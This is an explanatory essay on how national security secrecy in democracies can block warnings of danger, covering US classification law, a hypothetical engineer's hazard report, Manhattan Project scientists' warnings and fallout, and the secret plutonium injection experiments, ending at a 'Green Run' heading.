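# National security secrecy and early warning in democracies

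## How does a government make information secret, and where can that stop a warning?

A state practices national security secrecy when it withholds information from the public, and from most of its own employees, because an enemy could use it. All democracies do this, withholding weapon designs, the names of informants, the codes their agencies can break and war plans. They usually do it through classification, an official decision that information is a national security secret and that only approved people may see it. People who pass a secret to an unapproved person can lose their jobs or go to prison.

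Democracies that classify information also rely on people outside the government to find out what is going wrong inside it. A warning channel is any route by which knowledge of a danger reaches people who can act on it. The channel can be a colleague, a manager, an outside scientist, a legislator, a court or a reporter. Classification can lawfully close most of these channels, even when the official who classified the information was not thinking about any danger.

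### Sen's argument about famine

The best-known argument that open societies detect danger early comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule as late as 1943, and by Sen's account they stopped with independence. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, but nearly 30 million people died there in the famine of 1958–61, and for three years the government did not correct the policies that caused it.

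Rulers do not starve in a famine, but those who face elections and hostile newspapers can lose office over one, which gives them an incentive to prevent it. They also get better information, because reporters bring news from distant districts that local officials would rather not send upward. This is why Sen called a free press and an active opposition "the best early-warning system" for a country under threat of famine. According to Sen, censorship led China's leaders to believe, as the famine there neared its peak, that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

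*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen's rule with the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which struck democratic India, and objects that his argument rests partly on assumptions about human motivation. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, reads Sen's condition more narrowly. According to the post, Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe still met the condition, despite harassment and censorship, because Zimbabwean newspapers would have reported a famine and Burmese ones would not.

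Both sides of that dispute assume that a reporter can get the facts. This is reasonable for hunger, because anyone who walks through a village can see it and nobody needs a permit to ask the price of rice. But a secret weapon is kept where reporters can't go, and the people who understand a flaw in it have signed agreements not to disclose it. A newspaper may be free to report such a flaw but have no lawful way to learn about it.

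### How the United States classifies information

Congress has left most of the rules for classifying information to the president. The main exception is Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which is secret from the moment it is created. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* suggested that lawmakers might want to examine the practice of leaving most rules to the president.

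Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs everything else and remains in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, applied the order in an August 2026 notice setting out which agencies may keep old secrets (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's list of notices up to November does not mention a successor to the order.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of installations. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do. The level depends on the severity of that damage: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally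 grave damage. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and to choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level.

Original classification is the initial decision that something is secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may make it. In fiscal 2011, 2,362 people had this authority, then the lowest number on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Everyone else does derivative classification. An employee who summarizes a secret document carries its marking over to the new one. An employee who writes about a subject that has a classification guide applies the markings in the guide, which lists which facts are secret and at what level. Derivative classification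 requires no special authority, only training every two years that emphasizes avoiding overclassification (classifying information whose release would do no real harm, or at a higher level than needed).

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is official approval, after vetting, for access up to a given level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that an authorized job requires the particular information. A compartment further limits a secret to named people who need it for their work, so a clearance alone is not enough, however high. The strictest form of compartment is a special access program, which only a handful of top officials may create. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traced compartments in American weapons research to a committee of civilian scientists in 1940, who adopted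 them largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret.

The nondisclosure agreement still binds signers after they leave the job. Many versions, especially those of the intelligence agencies, also require signers to submit their writings for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

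The classifier sets an end date for each secret, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Records of permanent historical value become public automatically on the last day of their twenty-fifth year, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless the agency has an exemption. Obama allowed nine grounds for exemption, with stricter tests at 50 and 75 years. Seven bodies on the ISOO list, including the CIA and the United States Mint, may keep some information secret beyond 75 years.

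Several other laws support the executive order on classification. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its first exemption lets agencies withhold records properly classified under an executive order. If the existence of a record is itself secret, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has the record. An agency may also classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that senior officials direct the decision document by document.

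The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it, if the giver has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The main provisions cover information that fits that phrase, whether or not it is marked classified, because Congress wrote them before the modern marking system existed. American courts have not accepted a public-interest defence, in which someone accused of revealing a secret argues that the public benefit outweighed the harm.

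The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a court on national security grounds. The Supreme Court set its terms in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department must formally claim the privilege, and the judge decides, sometimes without reading the evidence, whether disclosing it would pose a reasonable danger. If the case cannot go on without the evidence, the judge dismisses it.

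### An engineer finds a hazard

Suppose an engineer at a private contractor works on a secret Army missile. Her tests on aged samples show that the propellant breaks down after several hot summers and can catch fire in storage. The Army keeps the missiles at depots near towns. The work is a special access program, and even the propellant's existence is classified Secret.

Her memo is secret as soon as she writes it, though nobody has decided to hide a fire risk. The program's classification guide, which a senior official approved years earlier, lists weaknesses of the missile as Secret, so she copies the marking. Obama barred officials from classifying anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But that ban depends on the purpose, and the Army has a respectable one here, because an enemy who knew of the flaw could exploit it.

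The colleague she would most like to consult designs storage buildings for the Army's ordinary missiles. His Top Secret clearance does not help, because he is outside the compartment. If he has noticed odd temperature readings at one of the depots, neither of them will find out what the other knows.

Her manager is inside the compartment, so no secrecy rule stops her from telling him. That may often be enough, but how far the warning goes from there depends on people above him. The agency head, or a designee, may disclose classified information to people without clearance, such as local fire chiefs, "to respond to an imminent threat to life". A propellant that might fail in some future August may not count as an imminent threat, and the information would stay classified, so the fire chiefs could not simply pass it on to residents. In exceptional cases, agency heads may also declassify information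 because the public interest outweighs the damage, but the choice is theirs alone and nobody can ask a judge to review it.

If the manager does nothing, she can go to an inspector general, an official inside the agency who investigates complaints and reports to its head and to Congress. She can also challenge the marking. Obama wrote that people with clearances are "encouraged and expected" to do so when they think a marking is improper. He promised that they would not suffer for it and let them appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. ISOO's director rewrote the panel's appeal procedures in August 2026 and, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), described the reforms as critical and long called for. Even a quick panel can rule only on whether the memo is properly secret, and cannot order the missiles moved.

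An outside scientist, say a university chemist, might be able to check her result in an afternoon. But showing him the data would be a leak, an unauthorized disclosure of secret information to someone without clearance for it. If she wanted to publish a paper on the chemistry, the reviewers would have to approve it first. The chemist can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Army can decline to confirm that any such records exist. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so he is free to study propellants on his own, but he would have to guess which one to study. Even if the test data were left unclassified, he might not be able to get it for much longer. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to let the defense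 secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" as well.

Her chances look better with a legislator. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, and members need no clearance. But compartments also apply within Congress. For the most sensitive special access programs, the defense secretary may limit reports to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, so the representative of a town beside the depot may never hear of the missile. A member who learns of the hazard can press the Army in private, but must go through a formal release procedure to tell voters. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that, for intelligence, Congress makes the final decision under some of these procedures and the president under others.

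A committee that followed up her tip by asking her employer for the test records would now face another obstacle. In November 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal contractors, under threat of losing their contracts, to consult the White House about inquiries from Congress and to withhold any communications it considers privileged, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Executive privilege protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations and is separate from classification, so the order can keep unclassified documents from Congress. In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, Tillipman (2026) wrote that contractors must choose between an immediate risk to the survival of their business and contempt proceedings later. The order could face legal challenges, particularly where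 contractors withhold material that Congress has subpoenaed, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026).

If a depot burns and families nearby sue the contractor, the government can claim the state secrets privilege over the propellant's composition and the test results. Without that evidence, the families may be unable to prove what the company knew, and the judge may end the case. They cannot sue officials for breaking the classification rules, because Obama's order creates no right enforceable in court. A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act is a partial exception, because a judge may read the document in private and decide whether the agency classified it properly, though judges usually defer to the agency.

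The engineer can still go to a reporter, on whom Sen's argument depends. She risks prosecution under the Espionage Act if she hands over the memo, and at trial she could not use the danger to the towns as a defense. The reporter is safer, because American courts very rarely grant a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. But publication does not declassify the memo. The engineer's colleagues still may not confirm the story, the Army can refuse to discuss it, and residents have to decide how much to trust an anonymous source.

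If she tells only her manager, and he files the memo, the town must wait for automatic declassification. A memo from December 2026 would become public on the last day of 2051. According to the ISOO list, the Army may exempt information about state-of-the-art weapon technology at 25 years and again at 50, so release could be delayed until 2076 and then until 2101 if the propellant still counted as state-of-the-art. Those dates apply only to records of permanent historical value. A routine test memo may not qualify, in which case it can stay secret until the Army destroys it.

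## What warnings did the secrecy of the Manhattan Project hold back?

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program in which the US Army, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. By February 1945 it employed about 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Several of its scientists saw dangers that their superiors had missed or preferred not to discuss. Some of their warnings reached the president but failed to persuade him, others went no further than a general, and one probably saved the lives of factory workers in Tennessee.

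### Who knew about the bomb

In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing on nuclear fission. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, describes how rapidly this voluntary scheme gave way to a formal one under General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project. Groves went much further than the physicists and compartmentalized a whole industry. Each worker learned only what the job required, and many did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

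Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a policy in June 1943 that Wellerstein describes in *Documents from Restricted Data* as an attempt at a middle ground between total exchange of information and Groves's "need-to-know". Censors read the scientists' mail, and the scientists could not reveal the laboratory's purpose, even to a senator. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the rules did let them complain to a senator about the administration, and that he used this freedom to mail out the dimensions of a hole in the security fence.

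Newspapers and radio stations agreed to keep quiet. The Office of Censorship attached no fines or threats to its requests, and its *Code of Wartime Practices* (1943) addressed station managers as voluntary censors. In June 1943 the agency's director, Byron Price, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission or atom smashing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship*. An editor who complied could not print even a general article on what an atomic bomb might mean for the world. A network radio program nevertheless discussed the possibilities of an atomic explosion, apparently because nobody at a small affiliated station had checked the script, according to a passage of Groves's memoir posted by Isegoria in *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*.

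Most members of Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it. Officials at first diverted money from other accounts, and in 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that the leaders hid the sum in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what it would buy. One of them told a journalist. Speaker Sam Rayburn took the journalist aside and said a good American would not write about it, and the journalist complied.

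Lawmakers who asked questions learned very little. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a large plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him only that the matter was secret for national security reasons. Truman stopped pursuing it, a decision the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History attributes to Stimson's high reputation in Congress.

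Representative Albert Engel was more persistent. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Engel would demand an investigation unless he found out more. Patterson had told Engel that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel asked about waste because those were the rumors that had reached Congress. Members outside the small group of leaders could hardly ask whether the plants were safe, or how the Army meant to use a weapon they had never heard of.

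Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only when he became president, after Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. No rule barred vice presidents from the secret. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that an earlier vice president, Henry Wallace, sat in the project's Top Policy Group in December 1941. Roosevelt had not told Truman, who then had less than four months in office before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

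### Warnings of an arms race

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British then told him about the project. He concluded that the bomb's greatest danger would come after the war. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memoranda he sent to the British and American governments. In July 1944 he wrote that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security" unless countries agreed in time on how to control the new materials. By March 1945 he had added that simpler production methods would soon put such weapons within reach of any large industrial country. He wanted the wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, to start talking before anyone used the bomb, while they still had some reason to trust each other.

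Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, then sent him the report in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), and met Roosevelt that August. In September the two leaders signed a short agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). They wrote that the suggestion of informing the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, with a view to an international agreement "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

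Roosevelt and Churchill had heard Bohr and refused him, but they had consulted hardly anyone. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, found out at the White House a few days later. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) noted that the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had also taken worries about the postwar period to Roosevelt, who had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush then told his colleague James Conant, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that he was "much disturbed". Roosevelt had negotiated without the advice of the Americans who had studied the question, and seemed to have thought it "only part way through". Bush and Groves did not share the suspicion of Bohr, and in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush recorded that both saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. The agreement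 was so closely held that when Roosevelt died, responsible American officials had no authenticated text. Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to a note to the official edition of Roosevelt and Churchill's agreement.

The next warning came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first reactor. Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the work there, also sat on the scientific panel of the Interim Committee, the group advising Stimson on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he briefed the laboratory's staff on June 2, 1945, because he wanted scientists to take part in the decision. Nine days later, a committee under the physicist James Franck replied. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know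 about.

The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years. Scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own, and a larger stockpile would not deter a surprise attack by a country that feared being outgunned. Only an international agreement could protect the country, and bombing a Japanese city without warning might destroy the trust that an agreement required. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that even people who doubted an agreement was possible had a reason to delay using the bomb, because the arms race would begin in earnest the morning after the first use. Other countries might then take three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in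 August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The people who would shape the decision considered the proposal and rejected it. The four members of the scientific panel (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton) could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Stimson and his advisers also found the recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

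The public could not read Franck's argument until 1946, and then only in censored form. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the original with the version that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed that May. Army censors had demanded eight changes. Some concerned thorium, a possible bomb material that Groves was quietly trying to buy up. But the censors also removed two purely political passages, including one on how much might depend on the way the world first learned of the bomb. They blacked out another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein had to consult the original in the National Archives to read it. As best he could make out, the scientists feared that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", a statement that would not have helped an enemy build a weapon. Congress was then drafting the Atomic Energy Act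 and deciding whether soldiers or civilians would control the field, and Wellerstein suspects that politics explains most of the cuts.

Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, had helped to start the project in 1939. In the spring of 1945 he tried to reach Truman, but James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

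Because the project was compartmentalized, few people at any site knew enough to have an opinion on the petition, which limited who could sign it. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated uranium, the military stopped the petition from circulating on the ground that it implied a usable bomb existed. The objection had some merit. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

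Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents with Szilard's text, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation.

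Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the government did not declassify the petition until the early 1960s, and that Groves suppressed a poll in which more than 80 percent of project scientists favored a demonstration. That figure is hard to interpret because the most popular answer was a "military demonstration in Japan", which some respondents may have understood as dropping a bomb on a military target there.

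### A warning at Oak Ridge and a calculation at Los Alamos

The best-known safety warning came about by accident. Staff at Oak Ridge were learning to measure how much uranium-235, the explosive kind, their samples contained, and kept getting it wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and look. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place. Segrè insisted and, walking through the plant, saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution. When he asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and whether it would explode, he found that they had no idea it could.

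Feynman explained that the Army saw no danger because it knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. A chain reaction in uranium dissolved in water therefore needs less than a tenth as much material, and by Feynman's account perhaps a hundredth. Such a reaction would release a burst of radiation deadly to anyone nearby. The physicists who understood this had never seen the plant, which was being laid out by people who did not know the physics.

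Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be kept together. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, partly because stacks of boxes stood close together on either side of a wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space the boxes farther apart.

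The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He then said, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff were fully informed. The colonel thought at the window for five minutes and gave way. In *Process Wednesday*, a blog post about getting plants to take safety advice, the chemist Chemjobber (2013) attributes his decision to the threat. Feynman told the story years later and for laughs, so he may have sharpened the dialogue. Even so, Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about faulty measurements, and if the measurements had been good, the warning would have come later or after an accident.

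Secrecy did less harm to another check, on whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. In 1942, Teller had suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe checked Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes an interview in which Bethe said he "didn't believe it from the first minute".

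Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in 1946 as report LA-602. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast hot electrons would radiate it away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and the losses were still larger. The one "disquieting feature", quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, was that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 as the starting temperature rose. But only bombs much larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures, according to the abstract in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and the scattering of light by electrons would remove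 still more energy.

This check worked because the person who raised the alarm, the people who could test it and the director who could act on it were in the same compartment and free to argue. It was narrower than an open review. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found no evidence that the scientists asked civilian leaders whether any remaining risk was acceptable. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, raised that objection in 1946 before an underwater test. By then the debate was partly public. Bethe (1946) discussed the ignition of air and water in the *Bulletin*, although the government kept LA-602 secret until 1973.

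### Fallout and radiation sickness

The project's scientists could at least warn each other, but the ranchers of New Mexico had no part in the work and no reason to suspect a danger. After the Army exploded the first bomb there in the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, it announced that an ammunition magazine had blown up. Radioactive dust drifted northeast over ranches and small towns, whose residents got no warning and stayed where they were. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported to Groves that the dust was potentially a very serious hazard over a band almost 90 miles long. He advised holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. By then his staff had also begun to inject hospital patients with plutonium.

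In November Groves testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945). Asked about radioactivity at the test site, he said it lay on the ground right below the explosion, where a person could safely spend hours. When the chairman asked about cows that had changed color, Groves answered that they had grown some temporary gray hairs and were otherwise unharmed. The senators had heard about the cattle because any rancher could see them, much as Sen's reporters could see hunger. But Warren's report was secret, so the senators had nothing to check the rest of Groves's answer against. Congress did not extend compensation to New Mexicans downwind of Trinity until 2025.

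News of radiation sickness in Japan was harder to contain. Within weeks of the bombings, Japanese reports described people who survived the blast but then sickened and died. On August 25 Groves telephoned Charles Rea, a surgeon who ran the hospital at Oak Ridge, hoping to hear that this was propaganda. The *Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea* (1945) records Rea's advice to get "some big-wig to put a counter-statement in the paper". Rea also told Groves that doctors knew some of the effects of radiation, which depended on the dose, but that he couldn't say much over the phone. Five days later Groves publicly called the reports propaganda, according to *General Groves and the Radiation 'Hoax'*.

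Wilfred Burchett, an Australian reporter, reached Hiroshima in early September without the occupation authorities' permission. He got a story past the censors to London's *Daily Express*, describing how people with no visible injuries were dying of what he called an "atomic plague". George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* slipped into Nagasaki the same week and wrote about a mysterious disease in its hospitals. He sent his story to General Douglas MacArthur's censors in Tokyo, who never released it. Weller's son found the carbon copies and published them about 60 years later.

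In his Senate testimony, Groves confused two questions: whether radioactivity remained in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and how dangerous the bombs' radiation had been to people there. When senators asked about remaining radioactivity, he said there was "none". This was an exaggeration, but the bombs had exploded high in the air and left far less contamination than Trinity had. He also said that it would take "an accident" for radiation to kill an average person within range, since blast or heat would usually have done so first, and that doctors called death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die". He was badly wrong about this, as thousands of patients in Japanese hospitals showed.

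Groves may have believed some of what he said at first. The National Security Archive's *Reexploring the Manhattan Project and the Problem of Radiation Effects, 1944-1945* found that the Japanese reports confounded the project's leaders. Using the same documents, the history site Bunk describes a shift from ignorance to denial to willful deception, and notes that Oppenheimer and other scientists kept quiet instead of contradicting Groves. According to *General Groves and the Radiation 'Hoax'*, Nichols conceded in a 1987 memoir that they had expected radiation to kill and injure many people. In August 1946 John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which filled an issue of the *New Yorker*, gave American readers a detailed account of the sickness that six survivors had suffered or seen. The basic fact therefore took about a year to come out, and it did so because a reporter could interview survivors, who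 had signed no nondisclosure agreements.

### Would openness have changed the decisions?

Even if secrecy silenced the scientists, the evidence that an informed public would have chosen differently is weak. Franck's committee expected Americans to oppose a surprise atomic attack because polls had shown that they opposed using poison gas on Japan. Yet when Gallup asked in August 1945, 85 percent approved of the bombings. People who had just heard that the war was over might have answered differently in June, but the poll gives no support to the idea that only secrecy kept the public from stopping the bombings. Szilard's petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind either, since his advisers had already rejected the stronger case for a demonstration.

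Secrecy did greatly limit who took part. Roosevelt and Churchill overruled Bohr without their own experts present. The panel that overruled Franck was made up of four men who had helped build the bomb, and no diplomat, legislator or scientist from outside the project could tell Stimson that they were wrong. These warnings were heard, but by a much narrower group than if they had been made in the open. Given a day's notice, the people living downwind of Trinity could have left or at least stayed indoors, without having to win an argument about world politics.

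The secrecy also failed against the country that worried Groves most. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, a month before Roosevelt and Churchill ordered enquiries into Bohr. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, soon began passing secrets too. By the summer of 1945 Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than almost any member of Congress. The secrecy did apparently serve its original purpose, since Germany and Japan seem to have learned little of value. But the spying weakens the claim that telling the Soviet government about the bomb, as Bohr wanted, would have given away a secret that the United States still had.

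In September 1949, American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, writes that Truman was at first inclined to keep the discovery quiet because he feared panic. David Lilienthal, head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, and other advisers persuaded him to announce it, arguing that the Soviets would probably do so soon anyway.

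## How did US radiation experiments on people stay hidden for decades?

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor agency injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, the metal in the Nagasaki bomb. None of the patients stood to benefit, and few if any understood what the doctors were doing. In December 1949, the government deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine over farms and towns in Washington State. The public learned of the release in 1986 but paid little attention to the injections until November 1993. Classification hid both at first, but it explains why the public learned of the release so late much better than it explains why the injections drew little attention for so long.

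### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 Don Mastick, a chemist, was working with Los Alamos's entire supply of plutonium, 10 milligrams, when the vial burst and some of it splashed into his mouth. The laboratory's health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped his stomach but could not tell how much plutonium remained in his body. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994, traced the plutonium injections to that problem. Hundreds of workers would soon be mass-producing plutonium, and doctors remembered the factory workers who had licked brushes dipped in radium paint and later developed bone disease and cancer.

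Doctors can estimate how much plutonium a worker's body has retained by measuring the plutonium in the worker's urine and feces, but they need to know what share of a dose people excrete each day. Animal experiments had produced conflicting results. In March 1945, urine samples suggested that some Los Alamos workers might already be carrying a microgram or more. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with one to ten micrograms of plutonium and measuring how much the patient excreted, and Oppenheimer endorsed the plan.

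Doctors eventually injected plutonium into eleven patients at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge. The measurements produced a formula for estimating the plutonium in a worker's body from what he excretes, and the nuclear industry has used versions of it since 1950.

The doctors expected no immediate illness and apparently saw none. They knew cancer might develop after ten or twenty years and hoped to avoid this by choosing people who would die sooner. But seven of the 18 lived more than ten years, and five of those more than twenty, according to the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986). The doses ranged from under 2 to more than 90 times what the project then considered safe for a worker to carry. The youngest patient was Simeon Shaw, an Australian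 boy not yet five, who had flown to San Francisco for treatment of bone cancer and died within a year. The Oak Ridge patient, Ebb Cade, was an apparently healthy man in his early fifties. ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, though according to calculations in a 1976 scientific paper, six of the patients had received bone doses high enough to cause cancer.

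Hospitals differed in what they told patients. A doctor who said he had injected Cade reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. At Rochester, all the evidence suggested that none of the eleven patients knew they were in an experiment that could not help them. A Chicago researcher recalled telling patients that the injection was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others, which ACHRE considered misleading because there was no chance of benefit. At the University of California, some patients may have been told that the substance resembled others used to control growth, and some may not have known about the injection.

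Wartime secrecy was partly responsible. Even the word "plutonium" was secret until the end of the war, and many of the physicians did not know exactly what they were injecting, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. But a doctor could have told a patient, without naming the metal, that the injection was an experiment and would not help him. The injections also continued for almost two years after the name became public.

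### The memo of April 1947

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients because it revealed nothing the classification guide protected. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over from the Army on January 1, 1947, and soon overruled him. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes the officer who reviewed the report. He feared that its "coldly scientific manner" would make a very poor impression on the public, and that unless the doctors had the right legal documents, the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit".

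On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC acted on these worries by telling its Oak Ridge office to release no document that "refers to experiments with humans and might have adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Staff were to classify such documents "secret". Haywood exempted papers on treatments meant to help patients, so the order covered the experiments that subjects had most reason to complain about.

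No executive order limited classification to national security until 1951, so Haywood did not violate one. But ACHRE found that AEC officials told the public that secrecy should apply only to national security, while privately citing public relations and legal liability as reasons for secrecy.

The same officials were also trying to stop the abuse. In an April 1947 letter, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that future experiments have some prospect of helping the patient and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he used the phrase "informed consent". The 17 injections before his first letter met neither condition. The AEC also applied these conditions when deciding which reports of old experiments to declassify, so rules meant to protect patients were used to justify keeping information from them. In July 1947 an official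 at Argonne National Laboratory asked about releasing two of the plutonium reports, which the laboratory's biology and health directors thought would not harm the national interest. The AEC refused because the doctors had not given the material "for therapeutic reasons".

Haywood also wrote in his memo that Wilson had banned further work of this kind. Three months later, doctors in San Francisco injected the last patient, Elmer Allen. Two of them certified that they had explained the experiment and that he had agreed, but ACHRE thought it unlikely that they had told him the injection could not help him.

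In 1950, Rochester scientists published a parallel experiment with polonium in a book. The experiment's five subjects had reportedly volunteered after hearing about "the general problem". The main plutonium report, finished the same year, became the basis for safety procedures throughout the industry but stayed classified until 1971.

### The Green Run

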